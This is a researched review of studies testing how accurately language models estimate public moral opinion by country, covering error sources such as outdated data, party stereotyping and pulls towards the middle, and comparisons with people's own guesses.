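Prompting in the local language helped less for Spanish, which many countries share. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish prompt may produce the average opinion of Spanish speakers rather than that of a single country, such as Uruguay.

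The paper also compares the models with a baseline, the average response distribution over all countries. When the prompt named no country, DeepSeek-R1's percentages were further from most countries' answers than this average was. Three of the eight models, Aya 23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, weren't closer than the average to any country's answers. A researcher who has the survey's international results but not those for a particular country would therefore usually do better to use the international average than a model's answer to a prompt that names no country. The paper's main results don't include the more interesting comparison between that average and a model's estimate for a named country.

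To see which period the estimates reflect, the researchers used 75 questions that appeared in each of the survey's last three rounds, and a handful of countries whose opinions the models matched well. The prompt didn't mention a year, and the percentages from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the most recent round. This suggests that users who want a current figure can leave out the year. It doesn't show that a model can describe the opinion of an earlier period on request, which is the harder task in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*.

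In *Speak vs. Know*, the same three researchers named the country in the prompt for all 66 countries and regions, though only with open models. Liu and colleagues' three models had average similarity scores of 0.843 to 0.875, which correspond to errors of about 12 to 16 points. When the prompt didn't name a country, GPT-4.1's percentages were off by 7 points for Americans and 23 points for people in Myanmar. An equal split over the answer options would be off by 20 and 25 points, so GPT-4.1's default answer is much closer than an equal split for Americans but only slightly closer for people in Myanmar.

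### Studies that correlate scores with country averages

The studies with the most moral questions don't report percentages. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) uses an average score between −1 and +1 for each country and topic, calculated from the World Values Survey's 19 ethical questions in 55 countries and Pew's eight moral questions from 2013. Later papers kept the same surveys and scoring and tested newer models. In one of them, *EvalMORAAL* (2025), models reason step by step and other models judge the result.

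These papers mainly report the correlation between a model's scores and the survey's. Even a perfect correlation would leave the percentages unknown, because an average score doesn't determine the share of people who find a practice acceptable. A correlation over all countries and topics also mixes two kinds of knowledge, such as knowing that people condemn bribery more than divorce and knowing that Malaysians condemn divorce more than Americans do. A model with only the first kind could still achieve a high correlation.

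| | Survey, country A | Survey, country B | Model, both countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divorce | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Euthanasia | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Accepting a bribe | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The model gives the same scores for both countries, so its scores contain no information about how the countries differ. They still have a correlation of 0.93 with the six survey scores. To test a model's knowledge of cultural differences, a researcher has to correlate its scores with the survey scores across countries, separately for each practice. In the example, that correlation is undefined because the model gives each practice the same score in both countries.

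The treatment of missing answers adds another problem. In *EvalMORAAL*, people who said "don't know" or refused to answer count as 0, the middle of the scale. Suppose that everyone who answers in two countries gives an average score of −0.8, but that 20% of people in the second country don't answer. The second country's score becomes

$$0.8\times(-0.8)+0.2\times 0=-0.64$$

and it looks more tolerant, although the people who expressed a view are equally strict. People may be especially likely to refuse questions about homosexuality or abortion in countries where the subject is taboo. On Pew's questions, refusals receive the same 0 as "not a moral issue", so the score can't distinguish people who see no moral problem from people who won't say.

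A few of these papers report errors as well as correlations. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* reports a mean absolute error over all models of 0.36 for the death penalty and 0.51 for using contraceptives, on the scale from −1 to +1. Both are among the ten topics with the lowest errors. Answering 0 every time would have missed Pew's 2025 score for Americans on divorce by 0.08 and the World Values Survey's score for Malaysians by 0.19. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the models' scores aren't close to the surveys' in absolute terms. The models' scores weren't designed to be, since they come from comparing the probabilities of opposite statements.

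### Did Pew interview only 100 people per country?

Ramezani and Xu state that Pew's 2013 survey had 100 participants from each country. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024), the similarly titled *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024) and *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* give the same number.

The number of people that all four papers say Pew interviewed in each country is probably wrong. Pew's international surveys usually interview around 1,000 people per country, and the later papers may have copied the figure from the first. All four papers also say that Pew asked the questions in English, which is equally doubtful for a survey of the general public in 39 countries. This may describe the English version of the questionnaire that comes with the data. Researchers who use these data should check the sample sizes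 and languages in Pew's documentation.

The number of respondents limits how closely any estimates can be expected to match the survey. With 100 respondents, the margin of error for an evenly divided question would be about 10 points, and a difference between two countries would have to exceed about 14 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Even perfectly accurate estimates would then fall noticeably short of a perfect correlation with the survey. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is about 3 points before weighting, which makes the survey a much fairer test.

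### Countries and practices

The United States is among the most accurately estimated countries in every test of direct estimates that includes it. GPT-4.1's mean squared error on family values was lowest for the United States (0.25), Italy (0.26), Hungary (0.30), Sweden (0.31) and Germany (0.31), and highest for Japan (0.84), Greece (0.81), France (0.63), Taiwan (0.61) and Denmark (0.59).

The ranking doesn't split neatly into Western and non-Western countries. France and Denmark are near the bottom, while Llama's errors were smallest for India and South Africa, at 0.15 and 0.16. Japan was last for both models, and Llama's estimates for it had a correlation of only 0.13 with the actual averages. For Denmark, by contrast, GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.66, higher than for most countries. Its estimates ranked the statements fairly well by how much Danes agree with them, but were too far from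 the actual averages.

When prompts name no country, the rankings follow a more familiar pattern, with Western countries near the top. In Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, the United States ranks first of 66 countries, Canada third and Australia fourth, while Egypt, Bangladesh and Myanmar are last. India ranks 48th, but it ranked fourth of 32 by earth mover's distance when the same model was asked about family values and the prompt named the country. The questions differ, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable, but some of India's low rank is probably due to the prompt not naming the country.

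Much less is known about which practices models estimate well. The studies of direct estimates mostly average over their questions. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* reports average errors by topic, but they can't be converted into percentages. The best clue comes from the American scenarios, where the models' own ratings were about one point further from the human average when the standard deviation of people's ratings was one point higher. Errors were also larger for confusing descriptions. Dillion and colleagues reanalysed scenarios from another study, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and found that people were unsure what to make of them too.

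The scenario result concerns verdicts. If it also held for stated percentages, models would be less accurate on contested practices, such as abortion and doctor-assisted suicide, than on those that nearly everyone accepts or condemns. It may not hold, because models tend to spread percentages too evenly, which causes the least error where opinion is evenly split.

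## Why do the estimates go wrong?

Suppose a model estimates that 67% of Americans find having a baby outside marriage morally acceptable, but Gallup's 2026 poll found 58%. The model may have repeated the 2025 result, shifted its estimate towards its own tolerant answer, or learned from text whose writers are more liberal than the average American. We can't tell which from one error, but each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors across practices, countries and dates.

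### Out-of-date figures

A model that repeats an old poll figure will be wrong by however much the figure has changed since. Researchers can use Gallup's 2026 poll to test for this in models whose training data ended in 2025, because most of its figures are lower than in its 2025 poll. If such a model repeats the 2025 figures, its errors should be largest for the practices whose acceptance fell most.

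That comparison can raise a false alarm, though. An unluckily low figure in the 2026 poll makes both the fall and the model's error look larger. Suppose opinion hasn't changed at all, the model knows it exactly, and the sampling error of each poll has variance $\sigma^2$. A regression of the model's errors on the falls then has an expected slope of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

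instead of 0, which a researcher could mistake for evidence of recall.

A better test would use the six practices for which Gallup reports record-low acceptance: birth control, gambling, cloning animals, the death penalty, medical testing on animals and changing one's gender. A model that repeats figures from any earlier Gallup poll should overestimate all six. A left-leaning model should instead underestimate acceptance of the death penalty, which is 43 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. No one seems to have published this test.

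The best available evidence on whether the models' estimates are out of date comes from the World Values Survey. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus for percentages on ten of the survey's indicators in 40 countries. The researchers converted the answers into positions on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. When the prompt named a country but no year, the survey round closest to the model's position was older than the latest round by an average of 7.0 years for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

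These lags probably overstate how out of date the models' estimates are. Lag is counted back from the latest round, so random errors can only make a model look out of date. Each country had three or four rounds, and choosing one at random would give an average lag of nearly 1.2 rounds. Claude's lag was 0.97 rounds, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.25, so it isn't clearly different from a random choice. The lags of Gemini (0.67) and Qwen (0.69) are clearly shorter. Averaged over countries, the answers of all four models were closest to the latest round, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for a handful of countries. They suggest that models' answers match recent opinion more closely because present-day people rate those answers during training and because social media has made recent text plentiful.

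The evidence that models understate change is stronger. When the prompts named the year of each survey round, the models' estimates for the ten countries with a steady trend moved only 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) as far as the survey results had. Naming the latest survey year brought the models' estimates hardly any closer to that year's results. GPT's error fell by an average of 0.009 units on the map, leaving an error of 0.18. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which compares full response distributions over time, also found that six models presented attitudes as largely static and captured the direction of large shifts better than their size.

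Reversals were even harder to reproduce. The trend had reversed in six countries, and the models reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the change in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. The falls in acceptance that Gallup recorded in 2026 came after two decades in which Americans had grown more accepting of most practices on the list, so a model that extends the long trend would predict a rise instead of a fall.

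Out-of-date information can't explain all the errors in the study. Most of the 40 countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model relying on old data should underestimate both. Claude, GPT and Gemini did slightly underestimate secular values, but Claude, GPT and Qwen overestimated self-expression values.

A lag of a few years would also not explain a large error for most practices. American acceptance of divorce rose by 22 points between 2001 and 2022, or about one point a year. Even for a practice whose acceptance changed this much, a lag of five to seven years would cause an error of only five to seven points.

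### Recall or inference

If a model's estimates come only from memorized figures, they should be accurate for old polls and inaccurate for new or newly worded questions. Researchers can test this with a survey whose results were published after the model's training cutoff. They can ask the model to estimate the results with web search off, then compare its errors with those for surveys that could have been in its training data.

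The cutoff can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training, and that a model's output may give too early a date yet include invented events from well after it. For GPT-4o-mini, Gong and colleagues give a cutoff of October 2023, but Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, gives September 2024. According to *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026), training data also contains less about the last months before the cutoff, because other websites have had little time to cite and repeat recent material.

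Earlier rounds of the same survey are a more serious problem. On Gallup's list, a model could pass a post-cutoff test by repeating last year's figures. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, combined a language model with a smaller network trained on individual answers to the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. The system predicted opinion well for years when a question was missing from the survey, but only modestly well for questions that had never appeared in it. Chatbots don't receive this training, but they should also do better on repeated questions than on new ones if they have read about earlier rounds.

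Morris tested GPT-4o-mini on a question that he expected to be new to it. He gave the model the traits of 1,500 Americans who had taken a survey in June 2025 and asked it to answer as each of them. The question was whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, as part of a proposal known as the Abundance Agenda. The table compares the results.

| Answer | Survey | GPT-4o-mini |
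| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The average error per answer is about 21 points, compared with 4 points for a question about approval of Donald Trump. Leaving out the people who didn't know makes little difference. Of the rest, 39% wanted to limit the rules, so the model's figure would still be 20 points too high.

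Morris attributes part of the gap to the model's lack of training data on the issue. But Trump's approval in June 2025 also postdates the model's training. The two questions differ more clearly in how well a person's party predicts the answer, so the experiment may show that the model depends on party cues. Verasight, which published the report, also sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

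Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested recall in another way. In surveys from 125 countries, people had estimated what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Four models predicted the average of these estimates in each country. Given only the country's name, their predictions were off by 7.6 points (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 13.0 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Errors that large suggest none of the models had memorised the results.

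The researchers then supplied data about each country, including how many people were actually willing to pay, and swapped the country names. The errors changed by less than a point, which suggests that the models relied on the data rather than on remembered results for the named country. But a model with useful data in the prompt doesn't need to recall much, so the swap doesn't show how it answers a user who supplies only a country's name. Giving countries the wrong willingness figures also raised Claude's error by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. If Claude, the most accurate model, had relied on those figures, its error would probably have risen more.

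The clearest sign of recall on moral questions comes from Dillion and colleagues' study, where GPT-5's error was about 8 points larger for newly written scenarios than for published ones. Gallup's 2009 figure for divorce, which was unusually low at 62%, would allow a sharper test. If a model is asked for that figure, an answer of 62% is almost certainly recalled from the poll, while 69% is more likely inferred from the trend.

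### Exaggerated differences between groups

If a model relies too heavily on the fact that Republicans are more conservative than Democrats, it will overestimate the difference between the parties. The errors should then be large for each party but partly cancel in the national estimate.

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested this with 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration, the environment and trade. They gave models the demographic traits, party and ideology of real respondents and asked the models to answer as those people. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables list about 30, and several later sections contain only tables and figures.

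The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave the same answer as the real person 72% of the time. We calculate from the reported scores that always giving the majority answer would have been right about 57% of the time. The next table shows the median error in the share supporting a policy, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | All respondents | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
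| Gemma 2 27B | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

The errors are much smaller for the whole sample than for the parties, as expected under this explanation. All 31 models in the party comparison had a larger error for Republicans than for Democrats. Gong and colleagues likewise found that direct estimates were least accurate for conservatives.

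The researchers also measured how strongly each trait predicted the answers, because large errors alone don't prove exaggeration. On every issue, party predicted the models' answers far more strongly than real people's. They then placed real and simulated respondents on a single scale from liberal to conservative. The draft doesn't define its "Polar %" column, but if it gives the excess over the real distance between the parties, the typical commercial model made that distance more than three times too large. The exaggeration in percentages is probably smaller, because real people hold a mix of liberal and conservative views, while a simulated Republican who takes the conservative side on every issue lands at the extreme of the scale.

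Shor and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 only partly support their further conclusion that models do much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans. The model's average error was slightly lower for the 121 Black Republicans (26.9 points) than for white Republicans (29.0). But it identified the majority's position among Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 issues, compared with 24 for Republicans as a whole.

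Irrelevant details of the prompt also affected the estimates. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. The estimated share who would allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. That was the widest range among the 30 questions, and the extremes of 100 runs overstate the typical variation. The standard deviation was 4 percentage points for this question and between 1.3 and 4 points for the others.

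The researchers chose 2021 because it was the last year that all the models' training data were reasonably certain to cover, so memorization might have been expected to help the models here. However, the study doesn't test direct estimates or moral acceptance. On Gallup's list, relying on party stereotypes should cause the largest errors for practices such as abortion, where the real gap between the parties is already 55 points. It could also cause errors for polygamy, which 27% of independents find acceptable, compared with 17% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans. A model that places independents between the two parties would get this order wrong.

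### A pull towards 50%, or towards the model's own answer

A cautious model may give figures close to 50% for everything, while a model that treats its own moral verdict as typical will give figures close to that verdict. Psychologists call the second error the false consensus effect when people make it. Let $s$ be the survey figure, and let $v$ be 100 if the model itself calls the practice acceptable and 0 if it calls it wrong. With both pulls at work, the estimate is

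$$m=s+\lambda(50-s)+\kappa(v-s)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards 50% and $\kappa$ the strength of the pull towards the model's verdict.

A pull towards 50% and a pull towards the model's own verdict are easy to confuse when the model accepts a practice that most people don't, because both raise the estimate. For example, if the model accepts changing one's gender, both pulls raise its estimate above Gallup's 38%. They have opposite effects when the model agrees with the majority. For birth control, which 83% accept, a pull of 0.2 towards 50% lowers the estimate to 76%, while a pull of 0.2 towards the model's own approval raises it to 86%. A researcher could therefore estimate the strength of each pull by asking the same model whether it accepts each practice on a list and what percentage of people do. No published study seems to have done this.

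There is some evidence that models' estimates are pulled towards the middle. *Speak vs. Know* found that the percentages models state are, on average, more evenly spread than people's answers, which would give a slope below 1 on a list of practices. But a pull towards the middle can't explain the estimates for Kamala Harris in Parikh and colleagues' study. The polls were close to evenly split, yet the median model estimated her favourability at about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo estimated it at above 80%.

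Parikh and colleagues caution against reading those estimates as projection of a left-leaning preference, because their study measured only what the models predicted about voters. News coverage and online communities that favoured Harris could have produced the same error. The models had also seen much less text about her as a candidate than about Trump. Their errors for Trump were smaller and changed direction from poll to poll.

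Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, came closer to an experiment on false consensus. They told four models to play students in everyday situations, assigned each student one of two choices, and asked what percentage of the public would agree. In one story, students choose between writing papers individually and writing them in teams. When its character had chosen individual papers, Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% would prefer them, compared with 40% when its character had chosen teamwork. GPT-4's estimates were nearly the same in both cases, at 60.0% and 59.7%. Each model showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories.

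The researchers assigned the choices because the models nearly always picked the same option when left to choose for themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a view stated in the prompt can shift an estimate of public opinion, which could affect anyone who mentions their own opinion before asking for a percentage. It doesn't show that a model's own verdict has the same effect. Choi and colleagues also had no survey figure to compare with the estimates, so they couldn't tell whether the models were pulled towards 50% as well. None of the stories required a judgment about a practice like those on Gallup's list.

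### Too little text about a country

A model has less to learn from when few people in a country write online, or when most of its training text about the country comes from foreigners. Its errors should therefore be larger for poorer and less connected countries. Powdthavee and Geiger found that pattern for all four models they tested. But the share of people who use the internet explained only 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries, and income per person explained 11% to 27%. Poor countries also differ from rich ones in many ways besides the amount of text available for training.

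East Asia doesn't fit the explanation well. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are rich and produce a great deal of text, but in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, they and Thailand were among the five countries with the largest errors. Iran had the smallest. Japan was also the hardest country for both models in Dillion and colleagues' study of family values.

One possible reason is that much of that text isn't in English. Prompting in the local language might help if models failed to use what they had read in other languages, but it made almost no difference when Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 for Germany and China. Changes in values over time may also contribute, because models tend to understate them. Of the 40 societies, 16 had values that had clearly moved in one direction or reversed, including all four in East and Southeast Asia. The two causes could reinforce each other, since *ChronoCulture*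 found that models were especially poor at representing change in many non-Western populations.

### What web search can fix

Search should make estimates less out of date wherever the model can find a recent survey. Parikh and colleagues' study of the 2024 election seems to be the only test of search on poll figures. In that study, models with internet access weren't consistently closer to the polls than the versions without it. Their figures changed more often but kept the same bias in favour of Harris. Gemini 1.0 Pro with internet access was one of the two least biased models for Harris, but the version without access refused to answer, so we can't tell whether search reduced its bias.

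The result may not apply to current models or to moral acceptance. The task was to predict an exit poll that hadn't taken place, so a model that found a current poll still had to estimate how opinion would change. Looking up Gallup's figure for divorce is easier because it requires no forecast. There seems to be no published test of whether models with search retrieve such figures correctly.

Even if a search finds every relevant survey, the model still has to choose between surveys with different answer options, such as Gallup's and Pew's on divorce. If it doesn't explain the difference, the user may mistake one figure for the other. When no pollster has asked about a practice, a search can find only related surveys, and the model has to infer the figure.

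### Which causes are established

Researchers have shown that models exaggerate party differences when they role-play respondents, and that they understate how much societies change. The exaggeration appears across many models, but the evidence concerns policy questions and matters less for national percentages. The evidence that models understate change comes from recent models and includes moral questions, but it doesn't show that a model is repeating a particular old poll.

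Accuracy also varies across countries, but sparse training text is only a plausible explanation. Recall is likewise only a plausible explanation for GPT-5's larger errors on new scenarios, because those scenarios could have been harder. Stated percentages are too even in the tests that measured their spread, but nobody has shown why. The evidence is weakest for the idea that models project their own moral views. Projection would explain why three of four recent models overstate self-expression values, but so would training text written mostly by people who hold those values.

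## Do models guess better than people do?

If a model's estimate of how many Americans accept divorce is off by 10 points, it is useful to someone whose own guess would be off by 20, but not to someone whose guess would be off by 5. People guess their fellow citizens' moral views well in some countries and very badly in others. In a study of everyday social norms, models outperformed nearly every participant, but the scoring favoured the models. When other researchers put the same questions to people and models, most of the models did worse than the typical person.

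### Guesses in 40 countries

Between September and November 2016, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 27,250 people in 40 countries, mostly through online panels. It asked them to guess facts about their own country, including what percentage of the population finds homosexuality, sex before marriage or abortion morally unacceptable. Ipsos' *Perceptions are not reality* (2016) compares the average guesses with survey figures from sources such as the World Values Survey and Pew.

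| Country and practice | Average guess: morally unacceptable | Survey figure | Guess minus survey figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, homosexuality | 42% | 37% | +5 |
| United States, sex before marriage | 33% | 30% | +3 |
| United States, abortion | 48% | 49% | −1 |
| Netherlands, homosexuality | 36% | 5% | +31 |
| Netherlands, sex before marriage | 34% | 5% | +29 |
| Netherlands, abortion | 37% | 8% | +29 |
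| Norway, homosexuality | 22% | 5% | +17 |
| Russia, homosexuality | 79% | 72% | +7 |
| Indonesia, homosexuality | 79% | 93% | −14 |
| Turkey, sex before marriage | 72% | 91% | −19 |

The American guesses missed by 3 points on average and the Dutch ones by 30. General knowledge doesn't explain the difference. On five factual questions about their own country, the Dutch were the most accurate of the 40 nationalities and the Americans the fifth least accurate.

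Ipsos suggests that Americans know what other Americans think about abortion because they hear so much debate about it. Opinion has also hardly changed, which probably helps. Pew Research Center found that 48% called abortion morally wrong in 2017 and 47% in 2025.

Some of the gap in other countries may arise because people misreport their own views in surveys. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, warn that when a topic carries stigma, people's answers about others may be more accurate than their answers about themselves. This is unlikely to explain the Dutch figures, because for the guess of 36% to be right, about six in seven of the Dutch people who disapprove of homosexuality would have had to hide it from the pollster.

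### Why guesses drift towards the middle

In eight of the table's ten rows, the average guess is closer to 50% than the survey figure. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) found the same pattern in people's guesses about the size of groups such as immigrants, Muslims and Christians. In an Ipsos survey of 11,527 people in 14 countries, respondents overestimated small groups or underestimated large ones on 95 of 98 items.

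The explanation they propose is that people sensibly distrust extreme impressions. A Dutch person who has never heard anyone condemn homosexuality may suspect that their friends aren't typical, and guess a less extreme share. Landy and colleagues also assume that people think of a share $p$ as the odds $p/(1-p)$, on a logarithmic scale. If $q$ is the share a person considers typical of groups in general, their guess $g$ is given by

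$$\log\frac{g}{1-g}=\gamma\log\frac{p}{1-p}+(1-\gamma)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on what they know about this particular group. Even someone with unbiased information would then misstate very small and very large shares. The root mean squared error of the guesses in the 14 countries was 17 points against the true shares, but only 6 points against the formula's predictions.

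Landy and colleagues didn't test guesses about moral opinion, but the formula also fits some of those. With $q$ at 50% and $\gamma$ at 0.4, values chosen to fit the table, the formula predicts a guess of 24% when the true share is 5%, and 72% when it is 91%. Norwegians guessed 22% and Turks 72%. But the Dutch guesses are about 10 to 12 points higher than the formula predicts, and the Russian guess is further from 50% than the survey figure, so a pull towards the middle can't be the only cause.

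Americans' guesses about climate policy are a clearer exception. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, while the average guess was 37%. A pull towards 50% would have left the average guess above 50%. The researchers simulated social networks to test whether people's tendency to know others who agree with them could explain the error. That tendency alone produced a large enough error only when opponents of the policy associated mainly with each other while supporters associated disproportionately with opponents. The researchers consider this pattern unrealistic. News coverage that gives critics too much space could also produce the error, but the evidence for such coverage is mixed.

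Bursztyn and Yang reviewed 81 papers containing 434 such perceptions, on subjects from income to politics. They counted a guess as correct if it was within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that standard, most people guessed correctly for only 20% of the perceptions. This may understate how well people guess, because if the standard deviation is that of the guesses, only 38% of unbiased, normally distributed guesses would count as correct.

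Lopsided errors are better evidence of bias, because unbiased guesses should fall about equally often on either side of the truth. In almost half of the papers, more than 2.5 times as many people erred on one side as on the other. People's guesses also leaned towards their own views and were less accurate about other groups, such as the opposing party, than about their own. Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge that researchers may be more likely to publish a study if it finds a misperception.

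Bursztyn and Yang's review doesn't support Landy and colleagues' explanation that guesses drift towards the middle. If they did, more people should be right when the true figure is near the middle, and Bursztyn and Yang saw no such pattern. The two results may still be compatible, because Landy and colleagues modelled average guesses about the size of groups, while Bursztyn and Yang looked at individuals' guesses, often about political opinions. Errors specific to one topic, like the one about the carbon tax, may matter more in Bursztyn and Yang's data.

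### One person's guess and the average guess

Ipsos's figures are averages over hundreds of people in each country, and an average guess can be much more accurate than the individual guesses. As with a model's estimates, the mean squared error of individual guesses equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. Americans' average guess about abortion misses by 1 point, but if their guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, the root mean squared error of a single guess is $\sqrt{1^2+20^2}\approx 20$ points. Averaging removes the scatter but not an error that people share, so the average guess about the carbon tax is still 30 points too low.

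Someone deciding whether to trust a model over their own guess needs to know how far off one person's guess usually is. A researcher who could collect guesses from many people should compare the model with the average of those guesses, which is more accurate than a typical single guess.

### Everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 555 Americans. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each participant rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of these scenarios, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

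The researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating of each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages, compared with 91% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured each participant's error as the average distance between that person's ratings and the group's averages, then counted how many participants had a larger error than each model. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded.

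| Model | Mean absolute error | Error after rounding | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed after rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

But the participants gave their own opinions rather than guesses of the average, so even a person who knew every average exactly would have an error whenever they disagreed with the group. We can estimate the size of this error. The typical human average has a standard error of 0.32 and is based on about 40 ratings, so individual ratings have a standard deviation of about $0.32\times\sqrt{40}\approx 2.0$. If they are roughly normally distributed, a typical rating is $0.8\times 2.0=1.6$ points from the average, about twice the models' error.

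The average of six people's ratings would typically be about $1.6/\sqrt{6}\approx 0.65$ points from the group's average, which is slightly better than the best model, GPT-4.5. Combining several models would help less than combining several people, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Three of the four models, for example, underestimated the average rating for reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants thought of hymns and prayers, while the models' estimates reflect solitary reading.

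Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate how appropriate a behavior is are reporting what they believe to be a shared norm more than a personal preference. That is plausible for belching in church but much less so for abortion, which 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats call morally wrong, according to Pew Research Center. Strimling and colleagues also list the difference between the two tasks as a limitation.

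If researchers scored acceptance shares this way, even a model with no knowledge of public opinion could look better than people. A person's own answer to Gallup's question would count as an estimate of either 0% or 100%. For divorce, which 74% accept, people who accept it would be off by 26 points and everyone else by 74. A model that always answers 50% would be off by 24, closer than every respondent. The same is true of any practice with an acceptance share between 25% and 75%. The study shows that models can estimate average ratings of everyday behaviour well, but not that they would beat people at guessing what share of the public accepts euthanasia.

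### The same question for people and models

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether they thought most other people would. There were 4,407 statements, and each person judged 50 of them.

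Each participant and model received two scores. The consensus score is the share of statements on which their own opinion matched the majority's, and the awareness score is the share on which they correctly predicted the majority's opinion. The overall score is

$$\sqrt{\text{consensus}\times\text{awareness}}$$

Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus outscored about a third.

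The overall score combines a model's awareness score, for predicting the majority's opinion, with its consensus score, for sharing that opinion. A model that predicted the majority perfectly but agreed with it on only 60% of the statements would therefore score $\sqrt{0.6\times 1}\approx 77\%$, below Mixtral's 82.3%. But most models nearly always gave the same answer for their own opinion and the majority's, so their awareness scores were close to their consensus scores. The models with low overall scores are therefore unlikely to have been excellent predictors.

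The test also differs from estimating an acceptance share because it only requires predicting whether most people agree with a statement, not what percentage do, and few of the statements resemble the practices on Gallup's list. Many of the models were already old or small when the study appeared, and larger models within a family generally scored higher. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that models would keep their advantage over individuals on everyday norms if people were also asked to predict the group's answers.

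### Predicting what people believe about others

In Powdthavee and Geiger's study of climate action, the models had to predict what people believe about public opinion, rather than public opinion itself. Worldwide, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but on average people thought that only 43% would. A model that predicted 43% would get a perfect score in this study, but it would underestimate the share of people who said they would give by 26 points.

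Telling the models how many people in each country were actually willing to pay helped only some of them. The error of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick fell from about 8 points, when they had only the country's name, to 5.4 points. GPT-4o mini's error rose from 9.0 to 13.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 13.0 to 14.9, because both relied too heavily on the actual figure. When the models received all the available country data, Claude was about as accurate as an ordinary regression using the same data.

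The researchers also used 24 questions to test the models' predictions of how much public support Americans think climate policies have. The average error was 3.7 points for Llama, 8.3 for Claude and 17.0 for GPT. Gemini gave no figures.

These results show that some models can predict the public's mistakes, but not whether models make fewer mistakes than the public, because the test counted people's guesses as the right answers. To compare the two, the researchers would have had to ask the models how many people were actually willing to pay. A model might repeat the public's error on that question if much of its training text describes what people think others believe, but the study didn't test this.

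### How the comparison might turn out for moral views

We can roughly compare people's errors in the Ipsos survey with models' errors on other surveys. When the prompt names a country, models' direct estimates typically miss by 8 to 16 points on questions mostly about family life and social values. The average Dutch guess about moral views missed by 30 points, so a model would probably be more accurate than a typical Dutch user.

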